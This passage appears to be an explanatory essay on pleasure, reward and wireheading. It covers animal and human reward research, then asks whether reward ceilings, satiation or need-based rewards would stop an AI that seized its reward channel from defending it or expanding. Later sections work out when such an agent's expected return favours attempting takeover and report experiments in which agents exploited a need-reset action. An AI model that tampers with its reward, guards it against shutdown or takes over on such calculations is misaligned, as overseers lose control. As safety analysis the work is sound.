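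The experiment separates wanting from remembered pleasure, but not from future pleasure. Sodium-depleted rats also "like" salt, so the rats in the experiment would probably have enjoyed it. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* treats this as part of a general pattern in which food tastes better to the hungry and warmth feels better to the cold.

The forum post *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* uses evidence of this kind to argue that people want things besides pleasure, and that programmers could not make a superintelligence safe by telling it to maximise pleasure. One commenter replied that a proper pleasure machine would stimulate wanting and learning as well as liking. Its user would then have no desire to get out, although someone deciding whether to get in could still object to losing everything else.

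### Electrodes in people

People can say whether brain stimulation feels pleasant. In the 1950s and 1960s, the psychiatrist Robert Heath implanted electrodes in the brains of psychiatric patients and gave some of them a button to control the current. His best-known patient, B-19, was a depressed young man. Heath was also trying to change B-19's sexual orientation, which Berridge and Kringelbach describe as now recognised to be unethical. B-19 pressed the button avidly and, according to Heath, felt pleasure, alertness and warmth when he did.

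Berridge and Kringelbach doubt that the stimulation gave Heath's patient B-19 pleasure. Heath never reported B-19 saying that the stimulation felt pleasurable or nice. It made him want sex and more stimulation, but it never replaced sex for him.

More recent patients had electrodes in the nucleus accumbens as a treatment for depression. They usually couldn't tell whether the current was on. One man noticed no change, but said that since he was in Cologne he planned to visit the cathedral, which he had never seen. He went the day after his operation. A woman said she wanted to take up bowling again after 12 years. In both cases the current seems to have made the patient want to do something without causing any feeling of pleasure. A woman with an electrode elsewhere in the brain first acted as if she were in love with two neurologists, then shopped without restraint, and later became tense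 and hostile and believed her sons were plotting to take her money.

Some evidence does suggest that electrical brain stimulation can be pleasurable. *Brain Centers and Positive Reinforcement* mentions early reports of "extreme euphoria" from patients with electrodes in the pathways that rats pressed fastest to stimulate. Stimulation can also relieve pain or distress, which may well feel good. Berridge and Kringelbach accept that some electrodes may cause real pleasure. All these patients were ill, and the published cases are few and varied, so the safest inference is that eager button-pressing does not by itself show that a person enjoys the stimulation.

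If an AI wireheaded by seizing its reward channel and defending it regardless of the consequences, its behaviour would resemble the lever-pressing. That would be good evidence that the AI was strongly motivated to keep the signal high, but an observer would need other evidence to conclude that it was in bliss.

### Surprise and happiness

Both brains and machines may learn by comparing what they get with what they expected. The reward prediction error is the reward received minus the reward expected:

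δ = r − V

Here r is the reward, V is the expectation and δ (delta) is the error. After each step, the learner moves its expectation part of the way towards the reward. Suppose it starts with an expectation of 0, receives a reward of 1 at every step, and corrects half the error each time.

| Step | Reward received | Reward expected | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
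| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

By the tenth step the error is about 0.002, although the reward hasn't changed. If the reward then dropped to 0, the error would be almost −1. Many reinforcement learners use a version of the error that includes expected future rewards, but it also falls to zero when the reward is fully expected. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a total value of 10. A learner that fully expects this receives 1 at each step and still has a future worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the error is 1 + 9 − 10 = 0.

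In *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014) gave people a task with uncertain rewards and asked them how happy they felt from moment to moment. The participants' answers depended on what they had recently expected and on the prediction errors that followed, not on how much they had earned so far. The same pattern appeared in a larger sample of 18,420 people. The FORRT catalogue of replication studies lists a preregistered one from 2021 that mostly confirmed the results.

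The model, which *Between Pleasure and Contentment* writes out in full, has roughly this form:

happiness = w₀ + w₁ × (recent certain rewards) + w₂ × (recent expectations) + w₃ × (recent prediction errors)

Each bracket is a running total in which older events count for less, and the weights w measure how much each total matters. Suppose someone takes an even gamble between £0 and £2. The expectation is £1, so winning produces an error of +1 and losing an error of −1. *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* fitted a version of this model to several groups and found that prediction errors had more influence than expectations. On average, the model accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in mood among people in the laboratory, and just under half in a clinical group.

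If pleasure were only positive surprise, a machine that fixed its reward at the maximum would soon feel no pleasure from it. The total would also be limited. In the example, the expectation changes by half of each error, so the sum of all the errors is twice the total change in the expectation. Since the expectation starts at 0 and can never exceed 1, the sum can never exceed 2, however long the machine runs and however its rewards vary between 0 and 1.

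A pleasure-maximiser could avoid the limit by making its machines forget, resetting their expected reward to 0 after every step. Each reward of 1 would then be a complete surprise, and total pleasure would grow for as long as the machines ran. Hedonium would then consist of minds with almost no memory. A reward-maximiser would have no reason to do this to itself, because forgetting would not increase its return.

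However, the fitted equation includes a term for certain rewards, so happiness in the model doesn't depend on surprise alone. If someone received a certain reward of 1 at every step, and each event counted half as much as the one after it, the running total would settle near 2. Happiness would stay about 2 × w₁ above its baseline for as long as the rewards continued. The model describes people's answers during a task with modest rewards, so it would be rash to use it to predict how anyone would feel after a century of constant reward.

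Blain and Rutledge (2020) found a closer connection between happiness and learning. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, subjects had to learn how likely a reward was. The size of the reward was unrelated to its probability, so surprises about size taught them nothing useful. Their happiness followed errors in predicting whether a reward would come, but not errors in predicting its size. On this evidence, a constant maximum reward should be especially dull, since it leaves nothing to learn. But *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* cites studies of perception in which people feel good when their predictions succeed, so a lack of surprise may not always be unpleasant.

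The same paper mentions that a drug that boosted dopamine strengthened the effect of prediction errors on happiness. This seems to conflict with Berridge and Kringelbach, who cite research in which raising dopamine did not increase people's ratings of pleasure. The findings could both be right, because being happy about how a game is going is different from enjoying a sweet taste. *Mood as Representation of Momentum* treats mood as the cumulative effect of unexpected outcomes, which plausibly describes how a run of luck feels but fits the pleasure of a hot bath poorly.

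### Pleasure as a feeling and pleasure as something wanted

A hot bath and a run of luck have so little in common that one may wonder why both are pleasures. Philosophers call this the heterogeneity problem. In *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire* (2007), Chris Heathwood considers two solutions.

The felt-quality theory says that pleasure is a particular feeling, which baths, music and good news can all cause. Heathwood rejects it because he can't find any such feeling when he compares his pleasures. The theory also leaves it unclear why pleasure and pain are opposites. Hearing a middle C on a piano feels different from hearing an F sharp on a banjo, but the two experiences aren't opposites.

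Heathwood prefers to explain pleasure by desire. Roughly, a sensation is a pleasure if the person who has it wants to be having it for its own sake. Someone who cleans a wound with alcohol may want to feel the sting, but only as a sign that the alcohol is working, so the sting is not a pleasure. Someone who wants to taste a beer may have no further reason for wanting the taste. On this account, pain is a sensation that the person wants not to be having, which explains why it is the opposite of pleasure.

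Heathwood's theory can accommodate an addict who craves a drug without enjoying it ("wanting" in Berridge's sense), because the theory concerns a sensation that the person already has, while the addict craves the next dose. Someone can likewise be desperate for a cigarette but indifferent to its taste. An experiment on rats is harder for the theory to explain. Stimulating the hypothalamus made them eat at least four times as much as normal, even though their faces showed no more "liking" for sugar and sometimes showed disgust. Heathwood could say that these rats wanted to eat and did not want the taste, but rats cannot report what they want.

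Suppose a machine stores its current reward, the number 1, in a small piece of memory called a register. On the felt-quality theory, that number is pleasure only if it produces the right feeling or is part of what produces it. Engineers could copy the register and the calculations around it exactly and still leave out the feeling. They would need to know how feelings arise to tell whether they had left it out.

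On Heathwood's theory, a machine feels pleasure only if it has sensations and wants them for their own sake. A factory-trained vacuum cleaner that no longer receives reward has no reward sensation to want. A reward-maximiser comes closer, because it favours a high number in its register. If it also felt something when it read the register, and wanted that feeling for its own sake, the feeling would be pleasure. If it wanted a high number only so that its developers would leave it alone, the feeling would be more like the sting of alcohol, which a person wants only for its effects.

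Heathwood's theory also suggests a strange way of making hedonium. He quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that pleasures are greater the more people want them. An AI that accepted this could increase the pleasure in a mind by making it want its present sensation more strongly, without changing the sensation. It is hard to say whether this reveals something about pleasure or a flaw in the theory.

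### Whether a reward signal could feel like anything

A reasonable argument that some artificial rewards could feel good starts from the similar roles that reward plays in a machine and pleasure plays in an animal. Heathwood also quotes the philosopher Richard Brandt, for whom a pleasant experience is roughly one that makes a person want it to continue. A reward signal can make a machine continue what it is doing, but making an action more likely is not obviously the same as making the machine want to do it.

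Some philosophers describe pleasure as a way of perceiving something as good, much as we see an object as red. Many reinforcement learners estimate how good their present situation is and use the estimate to choose their next action. A number alone would fall far short of pleasure, but such an estimate might be a simple kind of pleasure if it were part of a conscious mind.

Research on brains weakens the comparison between reward and pleasure. A reward signal is most like the part of the brain's reward system that supports learning, and a planner that pursues reward also has something like "wanting". Neither learning nor "wanting" guarantees "liking". Since rats can learn and want with little change in "liking", a machine could presumably do both with no "liking" at all. Even "liking" might not be enough for pleasure, because Berridge and Kringelbach cite cases in which people show "liking"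 reactions to very brief or faint stimuli and feel nothing.

Another difficulty is that two robots could act identically even if one gets rewards between 0 and 1 and the other gets the same rewards minus 1, as long as nothing can cut their day short. If the number itself were the feeling, the first robot would spend the day in pleasure and the second in pain, which is hard to believe when the only difference is where the designers put zero.

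A defender of artificial pleasure could reply that pleasure corresponds to the prediction error. If the first robot expects 0.3 and receives 0.4, and the second expects −0.7 and receives −0.6, both have an error of 0.1. This removes the problem with the zero point, but a machine that held its reward constant would soon learn to expect it and stop feeling pleasure.

In many systems, such as the factory-trained vacuum cleaner, reward exists only during training. A language model usually gets no score once it is in use, and even during training it need not receive its grader's score as an input. If a deployed chatbot has pleasant states, they can't consist in receiving reward, although training with reward might have helped to create them.

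Studies of positive and negative states in language models therefore look at evidence other than reward, such as what the models express. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), a technical report on the model, found that it expressed apparent distress mainly when users persistently pressed it to do things it was unwilling to do, and apparent happiness mainly in creative work and philosophical conversation. These expressions are weak evidence of feeling, because a model learns from human writing how people sound when they are distressed or happy.

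A language model's choices are harder to dismiss as imitation than what it says, but they could still be imitation. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), Valen Tagliabue and Leonard Dung compared what models said they preferred with what they chose in a virtual environment. The two often agreed, though more closely in some models than in others. The models' answers to a questionnaire about well-being also changed when the researchers altered the prompts in ways that should not have mattered. Tagliabue and Dung were unsure whether they had measured welfare.

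Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026) found patterns of activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that corresponded to concepts such as calm and desperation. Artificially strengthening or weakening these patterns changed the model's preferences and its tendency to cheat. The paper called the patterns functional emotions, but did not claim that the model felt them. Of the three studies, this is the most similar to Berridge's work on rats, because it changed an internal state and observed the effect. But the rat's facial expressions are persuasive partly because people make similar faces and can report how the taste feels. Nobody has a comparable check for a language model, because its reports come from the same training as the behaviour they are supposed to explain.

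## Whether a ceiling on reward would stop the expansion

Even if reward does feel good to some machine, the argument for hedonium also requires that the machine never stop seeking more reward, and most reward signals have a maximum. A machine that had set its own reward to the maximum could not raise it any further, so it might stop, depending on what the maximum applies to. Designers can limit the reward at each step, limit the total over the machine's whole existence, or choose a reward that levels off gradually and never quite reaches its maximum.

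### The case that a wireheaded machine would go idle

In the forum post *Artificial intelligence wireheading*, an occasional reader of AI safety research wondered why a superintelligent machine would turn the world into paperclips when it could increase the number that records its reward. The post suggests that advanced AIs would usually "brick" themselves, or become unresponsive. The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach similarly joked in a tweet, reproduced in *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*, that a superintelligent AI won't bother with anything harder than hacking its reward function.

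The essay *The Lebowski Theorem* develops the joke into a serious argument, using the example of an AI that gets reward for every smile its cameras detect. An AI clever enough to rebuild the solar system as tiny smiling faces could also feed its cameras fake pictures, raise the smile counter directly or bribe somebody to change its code. All of these would be quicker and less likely to go wrong. The same seems to hold for any other catastrophic plan, because an AI able to carry it out could easily take a similar shortcut.

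The usual reply, from Omohundro, is that a machine built to win chess games would not tamper with its count of wins. The essay answers that this makes safety look too easy, because if a machine can understand what winning really means, its designers should be able to get it to understand what avoiding a catastrophe means. Critics can respond that one failure would be enough for a catastrophe, even if the designers might succeed many times. A reward-maximiser is built to maximise the number itself, so the question is whether it would do anything more after tampering with its reward.

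If nothing can harm the machine, the view that it would sit idle seems right. The encyclopaedia article *Instrumental convergence* describes AIXI, the idealised agent behind the delusion box, as indestructible, and says that it would lose interest in the outside world once it had wireheaded. Every plan would bring it the same maximum reward, so doing nothing would be as good as anything else. A machine that could be harmed but didn't foresee it would probably idle too. An early, clumsy AI could plausibly disable itself this way, as Eurisko had when Lenat found it inert in the morning.

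Developers would probably switch off a machine that did nothing and try another design. One reader of *The Lebowski Theorem* expected this to happen within days, unless the machine had first built a helper like the one in Cohen's essay. Another reader objected to the word "bother", which seems to assume that the AI is lazy. People prefer easy tasks partly because effort is unpleasant. A reward-maximiser has no such preference unless effort lowers its reward, and a machine holding its reward at 1 loses no reward by having its robots do construction work.

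The machine would have a reason not to edit its own estimate of the danger to predict a 100 per cent chance of survival, even if that seemed the easiest option. By the machine's present estimate, the edit would leave it just as vulnerable and less likely to protect itself.

### A ceiling on each step

Suppose a machine has seized its reward channel and receives the maximum reward of 1 at every step. After each step there is a chance p that something permanently cuts off the reward. The machine's expected return, V, is the 1 it receives now plus the discounted value of being in the same position at the next step, if it gets there:

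V = 1 + γ(1 − p)V

Solving for V gives

V = 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

| Chance of interruption per step | V with γ = 0.99 | V without discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.3 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 91.0 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 99.0 | 10,000 |
| 0.0001% | 99.99 | 1,000,000 |

In every row, the machine already gets the maximum reward at each step, but it still does better by making itself safer because the ceiling doesn't limit the number of steps over which it collects reward.

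With γ at 0.99, the first tenfold reduction in risk adds about 41 to the return V, and the second adds about 8. Perfect safety would give a return of 100, so once the risk is down to 0.01 per cent, eliminating it would add less than 1. Without discounting, V is 1/p, and each tenfold reduction in risk adds ten times as much as the one before.

Ring and Orseau started with a reinforcement learner and found that it behaved like a survival agent. *On Reward Function for Survival* (2016) instead starts with an agent that tries to maximise its chance of surviving for many steps, and derives an objective with the same form as the usual one in reinforcement learning, given a suitable reward function.

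Protection can also be risky. Suppose a new layer of defences would reduce the chance of interruption from 0.001 per cent per step to 0.0001 per cent, but building it has a one-off 0.2 per cent chance of destroying the machine. With γ at 0.99, the machine's expected return is 99.90 if it doesn't build and 0.998 × 99.99 = 99.79 if it does, so it doesn't build. Without discounting, and with the same ceiling on reward, the expected return is 100,000 if it doesn't build and 998,000 if it does, so it builds.

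If the defences took no resources and carried no risk, both machines would build them, because a pure maximiser will take even the small benefit that remains after discounting. So we can't tell from the ceiling alone whether a machine will expand. We also need to know its horizon and the resources and risks that expansion would involve.

The effect of discounting also depends on how long a step lasts. If a step lasts a year and the discount factor γ is 0.99, a reward 1,000 years away counts for about 0.00004 of a reward today, so the machine has little reason to prepare for an asteroid due then. If a step lasts a second, a reward only about 17 minutes away is discounted that much. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* raises the possibility of banning agents that plan over the long term.

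*We should probably install cheaply satisfied preferences within AIs* considers giving an AI a goal with a short horizon. The AI would want a cube of tungsten to stay on a particular desk, and would discount the future by about 21 per cent a year. At any moment the cube is either there or not, so there is a ceiling on how well things can go. Half of the total value comes from the first three years, roughly how long the designers expect to use the AI. Everything after the thirtieth year contributes about 0.1 per cent. A fortress that would protect the desk for a million years therefore has a very small but still positive value to this AI.

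### Accepting maximum reward in exchange for passivity

Heinisch, in *Universal agents and utility functions*, discusses the "Simpleton Gambit", a thought experiment from Orseau and Ring that combines maximum reward with idleness. An agent can have maximal utility at every future step if it agrees to become a simpleton that always takes the same default action.

Whether the agent accepts the offer depends on how it evaluates the future. An agent that judges its whole history by the utility function it will have at the end always accepts. An agent that adds up the utility it will experience at each step, using the function it has at that step, weighs the immediate loss against the later gains. If it loses 5 units of utility now by accepting, and its utility rises from 0.6 to 1 at every later step, it accepts when at least 13 steps remain. A reader commenting on the essay described a third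 agent, which judges all future events by its present utility function and rejects the offer.

In the gambit, somebody guarantees the machine maximum reward for ever. A real machine would have to secure that reward itself, and a simpleton couldn't do repairs such as fixing a power cable. Suppose a passive machine receives a reward of 1 per step, with a 1 per cent chance at each step of an interruption that ends its reward permanently. Staying alert reduces that chance to 0.1 per cent. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the expected discounted reward from passivity is 50.3. Even if staying alert cut the reward to 0.6 per step, the expected total would be 0.6 × 91.0 = 54.6, so the machine would not choose to become a simpleton.

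Heinisch also points out that AIXI's rewards must have upper and lower limits, because they are part of its perceptions and it has only finitely many possible perceptions. AIXI, the original model of an ideal reward-maximiser, therefore already had a ceiling on its reward at each step, so adding one to a similar agent is not a new safety feature.

### A ceiling on the lifetime total

A limit on total reward over the machine's lifetime should be more effective, because surviving for longer can't raise the total beyond it. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011), a thesis about scoring agents by the sum of their rewards, limits that sum to at most 1 in each test environment. Without a limit, every agent could accumulate an infinite score in the long run.

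*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) defines an agent that goes idle. Any agent can be modified to behave exactly as it did before until its rewards add up to a chosen number r, and then to choose "skip" for ever. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, an agent modified this way can still rank as more intelligent than an unmodified one, so an agent that stops is not necessarily unintelligent. But this agent stops because its program has a rule telling it to stop. Designers who could reliably install such a rule in a powerful machine, and keep the machine from removing it, would not need to rely on a ceiling on reward.

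An ordinary reward-maximiser behaves differently. Suppose its lifetime total can't exceed 100 and it gets 1 per step. Until it has collected 100, it still wants protection. Without discounting, it expects a total of about 63 if the chance of interruption is 1 per cent per step, and about 95 if the chance is 0.1 per cent. After the hundredth step nothing can raise its return, and nothing can lower it either, because later events don't cancel rewards it has already received. It then has no reason to build a fortress. It has no reason to avoid building one either, so its behaviour depends on how its software chooses between equally good plans. (Limited numerical precision can produce ties as well.)

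This assumes that the machine is certain it has received the full 100. If it thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that one of its rewards didn't count, collecting another has an expected benefit of one millionth of a reward. A machine that was otherwise indifferent between stopping and continuing would therefore continue.

Uncertainty matters more when the machine's whole reward depends on a single fact about the world. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of a superintelligence that wants only to paint a particular car red. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 if the car is red and stays red, and 0 otherwise. It could always check the car again or add another defence, like the AI that wanted exactly ten paperclips.

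If reward is capped at 1 and the machine is 99.9 per cent sure of getting the maximum, its expected reward is 0.999. A precaution that raises its confidence to 99.99 per cent adds 0.0009, and another that raises it to 99.999 per cent adds 0.00009. Complete certainty would add only 0.001 to the original 0.999. A pure maximiser will still take the first precaution if it gives up nothing by doing so.

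However, a very small risk is enough to stop it. Suppose the project that would raise the machine's confidence to 99.99 per cent also has a 0.1 per cent chance of provoking people into repainting the car. Its chance of success would then be 0.999 × 0.9999, or about 99.89 per cent, which is slightly worse than leaving the car alone. This is an advantage of an all-or-nothing reward, because a machine that is already nearly certain of success has little to gain from doing anything dangerous. The advantage disappears if the machine can find a safe way to expand, and a superintelligence is more likely than anyone else to find one.

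In the discussion of *Superintelligence 12*, one reader suggested that machines should "satisfice", the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. A machine that treated 99.9 per cent as good enough could stop there. But a plan to conquer the solar system would also pass that test, so the machine would need another reason to choose a plan without expansion. Another reader proposed limiting the energy used by the AI and everything under its control. This would restrict expansion more directly, if designers could define "under its control" well enough to cover any helpers the AI built.

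Even a machine that could be fully satisfied might need a lot of resources to get there. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that an AI content with a single solar system would probably take ours. It might also see people as a threat, since they could build a rival AI.

### A reward that levels off

A reward that levels off smoothly, or saturates, has a maximum that the machine can approach but never reach. Let x be the amount of matter the machine controls, in some convenient unit, and suppose that its reward is

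R = x/(1 + x).

Suppose a machine's reward approaches 1 but never reaches it, so that 9 units give 0.9, 99 units give 0.99, and 999 units give 0.999. Each tenfold expansion adds about a tenth as much reward as the previous one. Because expanding always adds some reward, this machine has even less reason to stop than one whose reward has a hard limit it can reach.

A cost gives it a stopping point. If each unit of matter reduces the machine's reward by c, the best amount to control is

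x = 1/√c − 1.

The machine stops at 99 units when the penalty per unit, c, is 0.0001, and at 999 when c is a hundredth of that. As c approaches zero, the best number of units grows without limit.

A reward that levels off makes the machine more cautious about gambling. Suppose it has 9 units and can take a 50 per cent chance of getting a million, losing everything if it fails. Its expected reward from the gamble is about 0.5, compared with the 0.9 it already has, so it refuses. If its reward equalled the number of units it had, the expected reward would be 500,000 and it would accept. A saturating reward therefore offers some protection while takeover is risky for the machine, but much less once the machine can take over safely.

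Most machines would probably want more than one thing. *If Anyone Builds It* compares the human need for oxygen, which people can satisfy completely, with the desire for wealth or a better world, which is much harder to satisfy. A person who has enough air keeps acting because they always want something else. If one part of a machine's reward levels off and another, however small, grows steadily with resources, the second part will eventually drive nearly everything the machine does.

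### Making takeover a bad bet

Ceilings are more useful for discouraging tampering by a machine that hasn't yet taken control of its reward channel. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) discusses an agent that gets reward for making paperclips and can tamper with the sensor that counts them. The agent's designers cap the reward at M, a high estimate of how many paperclips it could really make in one step, such as 5,000. The cap limits what the agent can gain by tampering, and the agent still loses paperclip production while it works on the sensor.

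Suppose the agent can either make 4,500 paperclips per step, or make none for 20 steps while it tampers with the sensor, which then reads a million per step forever. With γ at 0.99, making paperclips is worth 450,000. Tampering is worth about 82 million without the cap but only about 409,000 with it, so the capped agent does better to keep making paperclips. If tampering took only five steps, it would be worth about 475,000 even with the cap, and the cap wouldn't prevent it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* predicts that a cap will be enough by itself only in some cases. It adds that the right value of M may change over the agent's lifetime, and suggests giving people a way to update it.

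An agent might get round a cap by replacing the program that applies it. Designers could try to prevent this by building the limit into how the agent makes decisions. Such an agent would count a reward of 1 as 1 and any other number as 0, so a reward of a million would be worth nothing to it. It would have no reason to turn the universe into memory for storing larger and larger numbers, and a threat to take away its 1 would have some influence on it.

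An agent that can receive only a single reward of 1 takes over only if that gives it a better chance of getting the reward than cooperating does. If its developers reward cooperation 99 per cent of the time, takeover has to be more than 99 per cent likely to succeed. Developers could therefore improve safety by detecting takeover attempts more reliably and making fewer false accusations. These aims can conflict with confining the agent, because a well-sealed system is harder to inspect. A much faster machine might also finish taking over before anyone could withhold the reward.

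The rule no longer holds if the agent adds up its rewards over many steps. Suppose each step of cooperation has a 1 per cent chance of permanently ending the agent's rewards, while a successful takeover would reduce that chance to 0.0001 per cent. With γ at 0.99, cooperation is worth 50.3 and a successful takeover is worth 99.99 (see the table above), so the agent should attempt a takeover if its chance of success is slightly more than 50 per cent. Without discounting, a chance of slightly more than 1 in 10,000 is enough. Binary rewards therefore still give the agent a reason to secure more steps, even though they remove the incentive to seek larger numbers.

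Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes something similar for less powerful systems. If an AI mainly wants a high score on each task, developers could give it nearly the maximum score unless they caught it undermining their control, with a small bonus for good work. In the essay's example, an AI called Alex won't give up a guaranteed reward of 1 for anything with more than a 1 per cent chance of ending in 0. Alex would therefore attempt a takeover only if its chance of success was more than 0.99 times its confidence that the developers would keep giving it the reward. If it was 90 per cent confident, the threshold would fall to about 89 per cent.

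In its essay on a "spillway" motivation, Redwood Research suggests channelling an AI's cheating into a desire for high scores, which developers could satisfy. If the AI knew it would get the maximum score whatever it did, that desire should no longer affect its choices. Redwood compares the desire to hunger. Most hungry people would steal if they had no other way to eat, so a stable society tries to make sure they don't have to.

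This is a modest form of the idle view. A satisfied AI might try less hard, for example by giving up on a program after the tenth failed test. It might also have other goals. If 90 per cent of its unwanted motivation took few resources to satisfy and the rest was a desire for power, that desire would still influence much of what it did once the first part was satisfied. Redwood doesn't expect the method to work on an AI vastly more powerful than humanity.

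There is also little evidence that present models have preferences developers could satisfy this way. The essay describes two trials that offered Claude Opus 4.6 a choice between a $50 donation to charity and a 90 per cent chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. The model generally denied having preferences of its own. It picked the donation in one trial and neither option in the other.

### Rewarding relief from a need

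Hunger also suggests a different way to limit reward. A homeostatic reward pays a machine for reducing a need, and the machine loses reward when the need grows again. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested a version with three needs, each between 0 and 1. The overall drive, D, is the sum of their squares, and the reward at each step is the amount by which D falls:

r = D(before) − D(after)

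All three needs start at 0.5, so D starts at 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. If the agent reduces one need to zero, D falls to 0.5 and the agent gets a reward of 0.25. If that need then rises back to 0.5, the agent loses 0.25, so it can't gain reward overall by letting itself get hungry and eating again.

Adding up the rewards over a whole episode makes the limit clear. The drive after the first step appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so it cancels, and so does every later value except the last:

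(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (Dₜ₋₁ − Dₜ) = D₀ − Dₜ

Since the drive can't be negative, the total can never exceed D₀, which is 0.75 here. Metoyer proves that discounting doesn't raise this limit.

Under this formula, once all the needs are at zero, the machine can't gain any more reward, and it will lose some if they grow. If death counts as zero reward for ever, as Martin and colleagues showed for AIXI, a fully satisfied machine loses nothing by dying. It might even prefer death to a future in which its needs return. This kind of reward therefore doesn't create an incentive to guard the reward channel for ever. The incentive would return if the designers gave the machine a positive reward at every step for having low needs, because each further step would then add reward.

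### What agents learned when they could reset their needs

Metoyer ran the experiments in two small computer worlds. In the first, the agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In the second, it had to get through a locked door and pick up a ball. The agent earned a reward of up to 1 for finishing the task, and the reward was higher if it finished quickly. It also got the homeostatic reward, based on its needs to see new views, pick things up and open doors. The agent learned with PPO, a widely used method that adjusts the agent's policy directly.

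In some runs, Metoyer changed an action that normally did nothing so that it reset all three needs to zero. This let the agent interfere with the information its reward function used. On the first task, agents with the reset action succeeded in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. On the second task, they succeeded in 0 of 20 runs, compared with 20 of 20 without it.

Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each world and found that an agent could always get more reward by finishing the task than by giving it up. An agent that never finished could get a discounted return of at most 0.75, however often it reset its needs. With the reset action available, the best routes he tried used it once or twice, still reached the goal, and returned at least 1.46. When he replayed the trained agents from the first task on the same layouts, they got about 0.69 to 0.72. They had collected nearly all the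 reward available from their needs but missed the larger reward for the task.

The agents' policies stayed close to random, so it would be misleading to say that they chose contentment over work. An agent that picked evenly among its seven actions would press the reset about 14 per cent of the time. The trained agents pressed it between 6 and 27 per cent of the time, depending on the settings, so some used it less often than chance. They often picked up the key but seldom opened the door. Metoyer's summary is that PPO failed to learn the task, which he considers safer than saying that it learned to tamper.

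He suggests, but didn't test, that the frequent small rewards from resetting may drown out the much rarer reward for reaching the goal during training. An agent acting at random presses the reset about 91 times in a full episode, which keeps its needs low and already earns it most of the available 0.75. Almost all the agents on the first task reached the goal at some point, but of the 77 that did so and later failed, only seven had partly learned the task first.

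Penalising the reset action made agents much more successful. In one version of the first task, they succeeded in 1 of 20 runs with no penalty, 3 of 20 with a penalty of 0.01 per use, and all 20 with a penalty of 0.1. Metoyer had predicted only 3 successes at the higher penalty. In a simplified version of the world, the best strategy avoids the reset when the penalty exceeds about 0.011, which fits the change between the two penalties he tried. The need reward wasn't harmful in itself. In the same version of the first task, agents succeeded in 11 of 20 runs with no need reward, in all 20 with a need reward they couldn't reset, and in 1 of 20 with one they could reset without penalty.

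Agents without the reset action sometimes got stuck too. When needs grew quickly, many runs of the first task ended with the agent repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up again. This relieved one need while the other two stayed near their maximum, so the agents earned less reward than they would have by finishing the task. Metoyer also tried an uncapped bonus for every pick-up. Agents exploited it in all 20 runs, with about 297 pick-ups and a bonus of 77 per episode. The homeostatic limit removed the advantage of repeating pick-ups, but it didn't ensure that the algorithm would find the best strategy.

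The experiments cover two simple worlds and mostly one configuration of a single algorithm, and the check on the best strategies came after the training runs. They show that a limit on total reward can fail to protect a task even when finishing the task yields more reward. They provide no evidence on whether a wireheaded machine would seek resources or go idle, because nothing in these worlds threatened the reset action and the agents had no materials to defend it. Testing that would require a threat to the reset action, materials for defending it, and an agent able to plan far enough ahead to anticipate the threat.

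## What finite processing capacity allows

An agent with materials to spare might use them to store a larger reward instead of defending the one it already has. Whether this helps depends on how its computer stores the reward number.

If a robot vacuum cleaner stores its reward in an eight-bit register, which can hold numbers up to 255, more matter can't raise its reward once it has written 255 there. Trying to raise it could even set it back to 0, because many registers return to 0 when a program adds 1 to their maximum, like an old car's odometer after 99,999 miles.

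If the robot can add bits to the register, each extra bit roughly doubles the maximum, because a register of n bits holds up to 2ⁿ − 1. Doubling the number of bits roughly squares the maximum. Total pleasure across separate minds grows much more slowly, because twice the matter runs only twice as many minds. The table assumes that one unit of matter provides either 64 bits of memory or one mind with a pleasure of 1.

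| Matter | Fixed 64-bit register | Extensible register | Separate minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 1 |
| 2 units | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 2 |
| 10 units | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 4.6 × 10¹⁹² | 10 |

This arithmetic uses invented units, and a real mind would need far more matter than 64 bits do. But the three columns would grow the same way in any units.

The difference matters most when expansion is risky. Suppose each agent has one unit of matter and can stake it to win a second unit, losing everything if the gamble fails. The agent with the fixed register should refuse, because a second unit is useless to it. A pleasure-maximiser should accept if its chance of winning is above 50 per cent. The agent with the extensible register should accept if its chance is better than about 1 in 18 quintillion (1.8 × 10¹⁹), because winning would multiply its reward by that much.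 An agent that kept accepting gambles at such odds would almost certainly lose everything, so it is unlikely to be the patient builder of defences that Cohen describes.

Agents in a simulation showed a much milder version of this problem. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) presents software that runs small, approximate versions of AIXI and related agents. Two of the agents explored a maze in search of observations they considered unlikely. After 200 steps, the agent whose score for an unlikely observation had an upper limit had explored about 87 per cent of the maze on average, compared with about 73 per cent for the agent whose score had no limit. According to Aslanides, the second agent explored less because it tended to chase ever less probable observations, for which the score kept rising.

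### The universe as memory

Yampolskiy lists a similar danger among the ways a machine might wirehead. A machine that pursues reward too strongly could try to convert all the matter in the universe into memory to store a larger and larger number. The result would be a little like hedonium, since both are uniform and fill the universe, but memory that stores a large number need not feel anything.

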